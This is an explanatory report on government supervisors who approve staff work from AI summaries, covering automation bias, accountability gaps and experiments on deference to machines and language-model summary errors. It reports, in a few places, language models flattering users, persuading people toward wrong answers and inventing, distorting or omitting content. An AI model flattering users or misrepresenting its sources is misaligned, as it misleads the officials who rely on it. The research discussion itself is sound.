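# Officials who rely on AI summaries of their staff's reports: automation bias and accountability in government

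## What a supervisor loses by reading only the summary

An AI summary is a shorter text that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, writes from one or more documents. In government, the document is often a report by an inspector, a caseworker or a policy official, and the reader is often a supervisor. A supervisor here is anyone in government, up to a minister, who approves, assesses or decides on the work of officials below them. Supervisors read reports before they sign off on a piece of work, which means approving it and taking responsibility for it. Many can now get a one-page summary within seconds, but whether it is enough depends on what they needed from the report.

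Suppose a head of inspections has to approve a 40-page report on a care home, and six more reports are due the same day. She asks the office's AI tool for a one-page summary. She reads that the home is safe, night staffing is adequate and the medicine records have small gaps, and she approves the report. Every sentence in the summary matches one in the report. But the summary omits the inspector's explanation on page 31 that he judged night staffing from rotas the home's manager gave him and never visited at night.

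### Three purposes of reading

One purpose of reading the report is to learn what state the home is in and whether anyone needs to act. The page served this purpose fairly well, since she learned the main findings sooner than she would have otherwise.

She also reads to judge the inspector's work, and the summary is nearly useless for that. A more thorough inspector might have spent three nights in the home, counted the staff against the rotas and come to the same conclusion, and the summary could be the same, word for word. She cannot tell the thorough inspector from the careless one because a summary of findings leaves out how each got from evidence to conclusion. The machine's fluent prose makes this slightly worse, because it also hides whether the original report was clear or muddled.

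A supervisor who reads only the summary also struggles to defend her decision to approve the report. If a family complains months later, a committee may ask the head of inspections what the evidence on night staffing was, why she thought it sufficient, and whether she knew that nobody had visited at night. She can only repeat the conclusion, which the committee already has.

Officials may also sign a statement that they have read a report in full. In VA OIG's *Healthcare Facility Inspection of the VA San Diego Healthcare System in California* (2026), a report by the Office of Inspector General that oversees US veterans' hospitals, the regional network's interim director wrote in a signed memorandum of having "completed a full review of the draft report" and agreed with the findings. There is no reason to doubt the director's statement, but a supervisor who had read only a one-page AI summary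 could not honestly sign it.

The supervisor could instead ask the tool for the weakest evidence in the report, and a good model might well turn up page 31. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), written by a civilian planner at the Pentagon, similarly recommends that staff there use an AI tool to play devil's advocate against a plan. Asking for weaknesses is a much better way to judge a subordinate than asking for a summary, because it sends her to particular pages with particular doubts. But if she reads only the list, she has a machine's assessment of the inspector instead of her own, and she cannot know which weaknesses are missing from it.

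### How a language model writes a summary, and how the summary fails

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text until it can predict what is likely to come next in a passage. To get a summary, the user gives the model the source document and an instruction, called a prompt. The model splits both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes the output as "new" text that resembles the patterns in existing text.

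The source document strongly affects the probabilities a model uses to choose each word, which is why most sentences in a good summary are right. But the same process also produces false sentences that look just like the true ones. The model selects which findings to include in the same way, without necessarily listing them all, ranking them by importance and cutting the least important. Many current models write working notes before they answer, and some products compare the draft with the source. These checks can catch mistakes, but their output comes from the same kind of process as the summary.

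A summary can fail by invention, by distortion or by omission.

Invention means the summary contains something with no basis in the source document. The page on the care home might mention a successful fire drill when the inspector wrote nothing about fire drills.

Distortion means that the summary has a basis in the source but changes its meaning. It might present a suspicion as a finding, or leave out "the manager told me" from the start of a sentence. Real reports contain many sentences that could be distorted in this way. *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog article on a national review by the same inspectorate, reports that 95 percent of veterans' facilities with a policy on such holds said that it aligned with state law. The inspectors did not check. A summary could shorten this to "95 percent of policies align with state law",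 which reads better but presents the facilities' unverified claim as fact.

An omission is something the reader needed that the summary lacks. A summary of the San Diego report, for example, could leave out a possible bias that the VA OIG team acknowledges in its methodology appendix. To avoid disrupting patient care, the inspectors had asked a liaison at the hospital to choose which employees they interviewed. A reader doesn't need that fact to learn the state of the ice machines, but does need it to judge how far to trust the passages on staff culture. The report's own executive summary does not mention it and has only a footnote that refers to the appendix. Losing caveats is therefore an old problem with short texts that did not begin with language models.

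A supervisor who reads only the summary cannot detect an omission. She may notice an invented claim if it conflicts with something she knows, and a distorted one may strike her as too strong. But the summary could read the same whether the rest of the report contained nothing important or a serious warning on page 31.

Experience helps a supervisor a little in spotting omissions. A head of inspections who expects a paragraph on medicines will notice when there is none, but she cannot tell from the summary whether the inspector skipped the subject or the model dropped it. Experience also won't help her notice that a finding is missing if she had no reason to expect it, and much of the reason for sending an inspector is to learn what nobody expected.

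Omissions also take longer to check for than inventions or distortions. If the page has 20 sentences, she can check for invention and distortion by looking up 20 passages in the report. A complete check for omissions requires her to read all 40 pages and ask whether each point belonged in the summary, which uses up the time the summary saved.

### Automation bias, over-reliance and the accountability gap

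Psychologists began studying overreliance on machines, especially in aircraft cockpits, long before language models. Their main term is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on something the machine got wrong. The head of inspections would commit one if she praised the home for a fire drill that never took place. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not mention it, as she did when she failed to notice that there had been no night visit. The term refers to the mistake made by the person relying on the summary, rather than the omission in the summary itself.

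The supervisor's case does not quite fit the definition of automation bias, because she never saw the contrary information and so could not discount it. It would have been automation bias in the strict sense if the inspector had told her that the nights worried him and she had still accepted "adequate" because it was in the summary. The wider term is over-reliance, which means relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies, whatever the psychological cause. The cause may be haste, a manager's instruction to use the tool, or a long run of summaries that happened to be fine. The distinction matters for remedies, because training a supervisor to weigh contrary evidence does little if that evidence never reaches her. The definition of over-reliance also implies that some reliance is reasonable, and how much depends on error rates that researchers have tried to measure.

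An accountability gap exists when nobody can both explain a decision and answer for it. The care home case comes close. The inspector can explain the report but did not approve it, and the head of inspections answers for the approval but cannot explain what it rests on. She can still close the gap by reading the report or calling in the inspector, but only as long as he understands his own report. Canter worries about staff who hand over so much of the analysis that they cannot explain a conclusion "beyond copying and pasting model text". If their supervisor reads only summaries, nobody involved can give the reasons for a decision. Canter's "nightmare scenario" is an agency that learns to deflect responsibility with some version of "the computer did it".

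His own example of a bureaucracy losing track of who is responsible involved no AI, though. A few days before leaving office, a department's deputy signed a memo ordering a new decision support tool but named no point of contact. The task went to several wrong offices and was weeks overdue when it reached Canter.

### The ordinary case for summaries

Senior officials have always worked from digests prepared by their staff, because they cannot read everything. Congress required about 500 reports from the US Defense Department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to official figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026). Requiring senior officials to read every page would mostly delay decisions. Courts have accepted that a minister may decide on the basis of a staff digest, so long as it includes every material fact, meaning any fact important enough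 that ignoring it can make the decision unlawful.

Without an AI summary, a supervisor often skims the report, reads only the first two pages, or reads nothing, so it would also be unfair to compare the summary with a careful reading of all 40 pages. An essay in Small Wars Journal describes how overwhelmed military leaders put off evaluations, awards and counselling before anything else, and how many of them paste achievements from one person's evaluation into another's. The writer's first such award in the Army arrived two years late, with text that had plainly been used for a different officer. A supervisor who reads an accurate page about each subordinate's work may therefore be doing better than before.

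People can also use the time AI saves them to think. Three members of a US Army brigade staff, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that with AI tools they produced three complete operations orders in roughly 23 hours each, faster than most brigades manage in such exercises. They value this mainly because it left the commander and staff "cognitive time" for conceptual work. They are describing their own achievement. They also stayed immersed in the material throughout, so their experience is better evidence for using AI in staff work than for a commander reading only the output.

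An aide who summarizes a report has read it. The head of inspections can ask the aide "was there anything about nights?" and get an answer from someone who will look foolish if it is wrong. With an AI summary, it may be that nobody except the author has read the report. The head of inspections can put the same question to the tool, and it may well answer correctly, but she has to think of the question first. An aide might have raised the point unprompted. Aides do sometimes leave things out on purpose, to please the boss or to steer the decision, and an AI model has no career reason to do that. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, since Canter describes AI models as designed to please and flatter their users, and expects them to worsen the "yes men" problem that hierarchies already have.

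### How common the practice is

There is little evidence on how many supervisors read only the summary. Most of it concerns related practices, such as inspectors putting raw evidence through a chatbot or staff drafting with one.

The VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) has documented its own use of AI unusually well. For the San Diego report, its team used Microsoft's Copilot Chat with standardised, peer-reviewed prompts to "review" interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations. The team then confirmed that the output was faithful to the source material, edited the report and took full responsibility for its content. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reported the practice in September, and Bureaucracy Times reported it again for the national review that the OIG released on November 12.

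These inspectors are far better placed than the head of inspections to notice when something is missing. They spent three days at the hospital, held the interviews and wrote the report rather than approving it. Even so, checking that an output is faithful to its source starts from the output, so it catches invention and distortion but can miss omissions. The inspectors do not state in the appendix whether anyone also went back through the transcripts for points that Copilot had left out.

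They state that their use falls outside the federal category of "high-impact" AI because AI is not the principal basis for their decisions or actions. TechTarget reported that the same inspectorate has faulted the veterans' department for not putting its chat tools for clinical use in that category. The two positions can be consistent, since treating a patient and writing up an inspection are different activities. But the test is awkward for a supervisor who reads only the summary, because it is hard to name any other principal basis for her approval.

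Pentagon officials' claims about AI use don't show how the people who approve AI-drafted reports read them. Rogelberg reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, claims users of commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of some 3.5 million personnel. By September the department's AI portal, GenAI.mil, had more than two million users in one week, according to an official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Michael's favourite example is a report to Congress that once took 200 hours, which he says staff now finish in five by loading the papers into the tool. Another official, who like Michael was promoting the technology, recounted that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for such a report and called it their best in five years.

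Canter, writing from the same building that September, saw no revolution. Staff officers there still make charts, write papers and brief their superiors much as they did in 1996 or 1956. The two accounts are compatible, because a person who opens a chatbot once a week counts as a user but may otherwise work as before. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025), an enthusiastic article on the military blog From the Green Notebook, comes closest to describing an AI summary sent up the chain of command. It describes staff officers who use language models to distil research into executive summaries and white papers. A commander who reads one of these is reading text that a model helped to write, passed on by a staff officer who may or may not have read the sources.

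The Roosevelt Institute cites an Ernst & Young survey of September 2024 in which more than half of senior-level government workers in the United States regularly used AI applications. The survey asked the right people, but "AI applications" could mean almost anything. A year earlier, mayors had reported that only 2 percent of cities were using AI. The institute takes the difference as a sign of rapid growth, and possibly of a gap between officially approved systems and what individuals do on their own. Official counts are least likely to include unofficial use, such as a supervisor pasting a report into a chatbot before a meeting.

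The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government, evaluated its own chatbot in the spring of 2025. According to the usage logs in GSA's *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) chat tools*, 3,959 employees, about 35 percent of the staff, tried it in the first five weeks. The median user entered six prompts, and only 2 percent of employees used it daily. Respondents to a follow-up survey named summarising, drafting and research among their main uses, but the report gives no percentage for summarising and no separate figures for managers. The survey also overrepresents people who had used the chatbot, since only 26 percent of its 281 respondents had never used it, compared with about 65 percent of all staff.

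GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that the number of generative AI projects in 11 agencies' official inventories rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. A project might be a chatbot for a whole department or a tool for one laboratory, and the count excludes the Defense Department.

The surveys cited here do not measure how many supervisors read AI summaries of their staff's reports, or how often they open the full report before signing. Agencies may not be collecting the records that would show when a summary misled someone. In a review that began in October 2025, the VA OIG found that the veterans' health service had no formal process to report or track safety problems from generative AI, although it had authorised two chat tools for use with patients' health information.

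## Experiments on whether officials follow automated advice

Agencies seldom know whether a supervisor opened the full report before signing, so most evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments. Researchers give people a task and an automated aid, make the aid wrong sometimes, and count how often people follow it. Few of these experiments involve officials, and the aid usually makes a recommendation instead of summarising a document. The results also seem to conflict. Some researchers found that people deferred heavily to machines, and others found that people ignored good advice.

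### Dutch experiments on judging teachers

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands that come fairly close to a supervisor's job. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. If people defer more to machines than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

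Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in three experiments, the first with 605 participants, the second with 904 and the third with 1,345 civil servants.

In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, which means following advice more when it matches a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

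The civil servants in the third experiment showed no selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, based partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to this kind of bias. That is plausible, but civil servants may also be less prone to it in general, or the earlier result may have been due to chance. Only one experiment, conducted with members of the public, therefore supports selective adherence. In all three experiments, participants did not defer specially to algorithms.

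Selective adherence would still be a problem for a supervisor who already has an opinion of a subordinate. Suppose the head of inspections thinks one of her inspectors is careless. If a summary of his report mentions gaps in the evidence, it fits what she believes, so she accepts it. A glowing summary surprises her, so she opens the report to see what is wrong with it. She does the reverse with an inspector she admires. She checks only the summaries that contradict her opinion, and she rarely finds out that her opinion was wrong.

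This goes well beyond the experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested a stereotype about a group, whereas the head of inspections may have read the man's work for years, and it is reasonable to look harder at reports from someone who has made mistakes before. She would also probably treat a summary from a human aide the same way.

### The cockpit experiments of the 1990s

The classic evidence for automation bias is a 1999 paper by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick at NASA. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) introduced it to the industry as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the fullest account of the design.

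Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button whenever the plane passed a marker or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right but that the monitor was sometimes wrong.

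The monitor did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. These misses were errors of omission. At six other points, the monitor gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these wrong instructions 65 percent of the time, committing errors of commission. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

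The students told the researchers that they thought the monitor was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They underestimated its accuracy and still followed its mistakes. This suggests that the warning many chatbots display, that AI can make mistakes, may have little effect, because a user can believe it and carry on as before. Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments tended to make more errors of both kinds.

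Students who had the monitor also performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A department could therefore truthfully report that a tool had made its staff more accurate, even though they had become far worse at noticing what the tool missed. The head of inspections could learn little from an average about a particular report in which a missing page matters.

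Skitka then tried some obvious remedies on 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some were told to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" on the screen each time. None of this had a significant effect on either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias and how to avoid it reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training. It had no effect on errors of omission, where there is no instruction to doubt.

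Before a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, researchers reminded professional pilots that they had five indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's alert. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false alert. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

These are old experiments with cockpit displays, so the 41 and 65 percent figures can't be applied to officials who read AI summaries. But the experiments do show that people can miss plain contrary evidence on the screen in front of them, even when they know that evidence is more reliable than the machine.

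### Whether accountability makes people more careful

Governments often respond to worries about AI by insisting that a named official remains accountable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces the errors people make with an automated aid. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than the other participants.

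*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* later reported a similar result in a simulated combat task. In the experiment, 52 undergraduates tried to identify targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

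Telling people they would be held accountable worked less well on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did behave differently, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise found that those who felt accountable verified more. This is only a correlation, and a careful pilot may both feel responsible and check the instruments without one causing the other.

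The students may have had little at stake until someone told them they would have to explain themselves, whereas a pilot already answers for the aircraft. If so, a supervisor is more like the pilot. She already answers for what she signs, so a policy reminding her of that may change little. It might do more if she really expected someone to ask her about a specific page, but these experiments did not test that.

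### West Point cadets and distrust of algorithms

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, even with evidence that the machine is more reliable. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

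Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use that case to argue that distrust can do as much harm as deference. They measured both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups comparable, they chose only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

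Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After they answered, they usually received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also told them whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

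Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These figures look low partly because they are shares of all the trials in the analysis, including those where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent.

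Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them better at using good advice. Some of these rejections may not have reflected distrust of the machine, since a participant who felt sure of their first answer would have kept it whoever disagreed.

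Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used a chatbot. Cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent correct in the practice rounds, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have a fairly good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

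The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was human or AI. This agrees with the Dutch result. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but an official with a new summarising tool may have only the vendor's claim that it has been well tested.

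Distrust also seems more common than deference when front-line officials describe their own work. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed such officials about the algorithmic tools they used. They most often combined the tool with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence on this point, though, because someone who defers without noticing cannot report it.

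People seem willing to rely on algorithmic support, sometimes too much, but dislike handing over the decision altogether. An AI summary leaves the decision with the supervisor, so she has little reason to object to it. She still signs, and may feel that the judgement was entirely her own.

### Wrong advice from language models

The aids in these experiments gave short prompts or picked one of two answers. A language model can also explain its answers and argue for them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the answers being explained are wrong.

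In four experiments, participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their minds. In most cases the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. One version was always right in the opening conversations, one was right half the time, and another was always wrong.

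Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon adjusted, trusting the reliable model 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, participants did not learn to tell the two apart. The consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the consistently right one 38 percent, but Jones and colleagues do not treat this difference as a real advantage for the wrong model. Trust started high and fell only when participants saw evidence that the model was wrong.

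The head of inspections is much closer to the group without feedback. When a summary leaves something out, nobody sends her the correct version that afternoon. She may learn of the omission months later because a family complains, or never. After 50 summaries without a complaint, she may feel that experience has shown the tool to be reliable, even though nobody has tested it.

There are reasons to expect an experienced supervisor to do better than the participants. Jones and colleagues chose difficult questions, and students in a trial run got only 47 percent of them right. The supervisor knows far more about care homes than most people know about the physics of canoes. The researchers also told the model which side to argue, whereas an office tool has no such instruction. Conversation was substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, so a one-page summary may persuade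 her less than a chat with the tool about the report would. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. The people who best resisted persuasion scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking.

The participants in the opening experiment were students, and much of the other research also has little to do with government. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors (2026)* lists earlier experiments in which people received wrong AI output on tasks such as trivia, mazes, choosing food, searching for medical information and answering questions from a law school entrance test. A field experiment with management consultants comes closest to an official's work.

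*Due Process on Hold (2026)*, a paper on American food assistance, mentions a randomised trial in which a language-model chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. That condition matters because caseworkers who need the chatbot's help might not easily be able to tell when it is accurate.

Language models may also be harder to doubt than older aids. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution (2026)* attributes this to their fluent explanations, which make the advice more credible, and to their equally confident tone on every subject, including those the user has no way to check. A cockpit warning covers a narrow range of events, so pilots can learn where it tends to fail. A summarising tool might handle both an inspector's report and a budget, and its performance on one is a poor guide to its performance on the other.

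### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because the teams compared different things. In their Dutch study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with a human expert's, while Skitka and colleagues compared people who had a machine with people who didn't. Both results can be true, because people may over-rely on algorithms and experts alike. If people followed a mistaken algorithm half the time and a mistaken expert half the time, the Dutch study would show no automation bias, even though half of them made the wrong decision in each case.

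Which experiments are most relevant depends on what the summary replaces. If the head of inspections used to rely on an aide's digest, the Dutch experiments offer some reassurance that she will not believe a summary more readily just because a machine wrote it. If she used to read the report herself, the cockpit experiments are more relevant, and they are much less reassuring.

The order of events probably matters too. The cadets and the participants in the language model experiments gave their own answers before they saw any advice. Changing an answer meant admitting a mistake, which may explain why they sometimes rejected good advice. The students in the simulator often got the monitor's advice before they had looked at the gauges. A supervisor who starts with the summary is in the same position as the students, because she forms her first view of the report from the summary.

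Expertise sometimes helps people resist wrong automated advice. Cadets did better than the public, but professional pilots shut down engines in response to a false alert. Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who treat over-reliance as a problem of limited attention. People are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot on their minds. The students in the simulator, for example, had to follow a target the whole time. Supervisors tend to ask for summaries on their busiest days, when they are also less likely to check them.

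Checking a summary for omissions can take an afternoon, much longer than the checks in these experiments. Students in the simulator only had to glance at another part of the screen, and they still missed two fifths of the events that the monitor did not announce. The cadets needed a few seconds with a guide. People who did not glance at a gauge are unlikely to read 40 pages regularly to check a summary, though officials may take their work more seriously than students earning course credit.

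A more accurate tool can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This behaviour can be rational, because checking a tool that is almost always right wastes effort, and total errors may well fall as the tool improves. But the supervisor will have stopped looking for the errors that remain. Language models summarise far better than they did a few years ago, but that does little to keep supervisors vigilant.

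Some over-reliance comes more from technical design or an organisation's procedures than from individual psychology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, considers all three. If an office gives its head of inspections ten minutes for each report, she will rely on the summary however sceptical she is. Army procedures could similarly require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, as Kahn and colleagues argue, and training the soldiers would not fix that.

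### A recommendation is different from a summary

In nearly all these experiments, participants could see the evidence against the machine's recommendation. The students had gauges, the cadets had a picture of the aircraft, and the Dutch participants had other evidence about the teacher. The researchers could therefore measure how people weigh a recommendation against facts from another source.

Someone who follows a wrong recommendation may have failed to check the other evidence, given it too little weight, or looked at it without taking it in. A supervisor who reads only the summary can make only the first of these mistakes, because she doesn't see the other evidence. Since the summary supplies the facts, the head of inspections could weigh every sentence of her summary carefully and still wrongly approve the report.

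It is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate the risk for an official who reads only an AI summary of an inspector's report on a home. The summary may be right on the point that matters, and she may know the home, the inspector or the subject well enough to ask a good question. But the West Point cadets' low error rate depended on their being able to see the aircraft. Accountability can reduce her risk only if it makes her open the report or call the inspector.

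In the cockpit work, the nearest parallel to a supervisor with only a summary is the set of six events that the monitor failed to announce. But the students still had working gauges in front of them. If Skitka had covered the gauges and left the students with only the monitor's announcements, they would have missed all six events except by luck, however vigilant they were. Experiments on what readers understand from a summary come closer to the supervisor's situation, because they compare the summary with the document behind it.

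## What AI summaries leave out and what their readers understand

A reader can learn from a summary only what is in it. Omissions are harder to count than invented claims, because someone first has to decide what the summary should have included, and careful people may disagree about that. Researchers have therefore learned more about what language models add and change than about what they leave out.

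### The Australian regulator's trial

In January and February 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, tested whether a language model could summarise documents as well as its staff could. The documents were public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Amazon Web Services ran the trial with Meta's Llama2-70B model. ASIC employees summarised submissions using the same instructions as the model, according to *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI because they understand the task* (Johnson, 2024).

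Five other ASIC employees scored the summaries without being told that AI had written some of them. They gave the staff summaries 61 points out of 75 and the AI summaries 35 (*Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*, Information Age, 2024). Three of the five said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial, so the scoring was not perfectly blind.

The gap between the model's scores and the staff's varied a lot by task. *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) gives some of the separate scores, each out of 15. The model came close to the staff on coherence, with 10 points against 12. Both did badly at picking out recommendations on conflicts of interest, where the model got 5 and the staff 8. On listing a submission's references to ASIC with brief context, the staff got full marks and the model got 5. That task, where omissions most obviously lower the score, accounts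 for 10 of the 26 points between them.

The assessors' comments, which the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz quotes in an article on the trial, include examples of invention, distortion and omission. For one submission, a staff member noted only that it contained no references to ASIC, while the model supplied analysis that was not in the document. The model also presented legal professional privilege, the rule that keeps lawyers' advice confidential, as a conflict of interest. In another submission, it missed much of the commentary about ASIC, including material on page 4 headed "corporate regulator".

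The model's summaries also sometimes stressed the wrong points. One opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement, which was not the focus of the submission or of the inquiry. Even if every word of such a summary were accurate, a busy reader would come away with the wrong idea of what the firm wanted. One assessor found a summary so unhelpful that they "would just go back to original". The assessors generally agreed that the summaries might create work, because someone would have to check them.

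ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, gave senators a milder account that May. "It wasn't misleading, but it was bland," he said of the AI's work. But some of the summaries contained incorrect information, according to AWS's report on the trial, and one assessor had warned that a passage "may cause misunderstanding". Longo left out the trial's most serious finding in his own summary, made without AI.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested one model, which later ones have long since overtaken, and the team had only a week to improve the model's instructions. AWS expected future models to do better. ASIC (2024) told a parliamentary committee that October that it was not developing the tool further, but its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* lists summarisation among its current uses of AI, along with making recommendations to human decision makers.

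### Conclusions that grow broader

Newer models rarely write summaries as clumsy as those in the Australian trial. A subtler problem is that they turn limited findings into general ones. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific journals.

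Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

- It made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense, where the past tense would have confined it to the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

If the summary had a broad conclusion and the original did not, they called it an overgeneralisation.

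In one of their examples, a study concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 shortened this to a statement that the drug is an "effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in such patients. The summary omits the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and a reader could not tell from it that these details had been left out.

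Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had broad conclusions when Peters and Chin-Yee asked the model only for a summary, and when they also told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
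| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Telling the models to be accurate made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they did not test this. An office that includes "be accurate" in its standard prompt therefore needs to test whether the instruction works.

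Several newer models did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect this is partly because models are trained on human ratings, and people may rate confident answers above hedged ones. But ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model they tested, produced 41 broad conclusions from the simple request, fewer than GPT-4 Turbo or ChatGPT-4o. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions, compared with 20 in the abstracts, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

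People overgeneralise too, so a fair test needs a human comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with ones that medical experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. But the experts set a high standard, which a tired aide summarising a report might not meet either.

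The measure is also strict. In a summary of a coffee study, changing "did not result in" extra heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them counted as an overgeneralisation, though most readers would take the two to mean the same thing. The percentages therefore show how often the wording became broader, and a smaller, unknown share of those changes would have misled readers.

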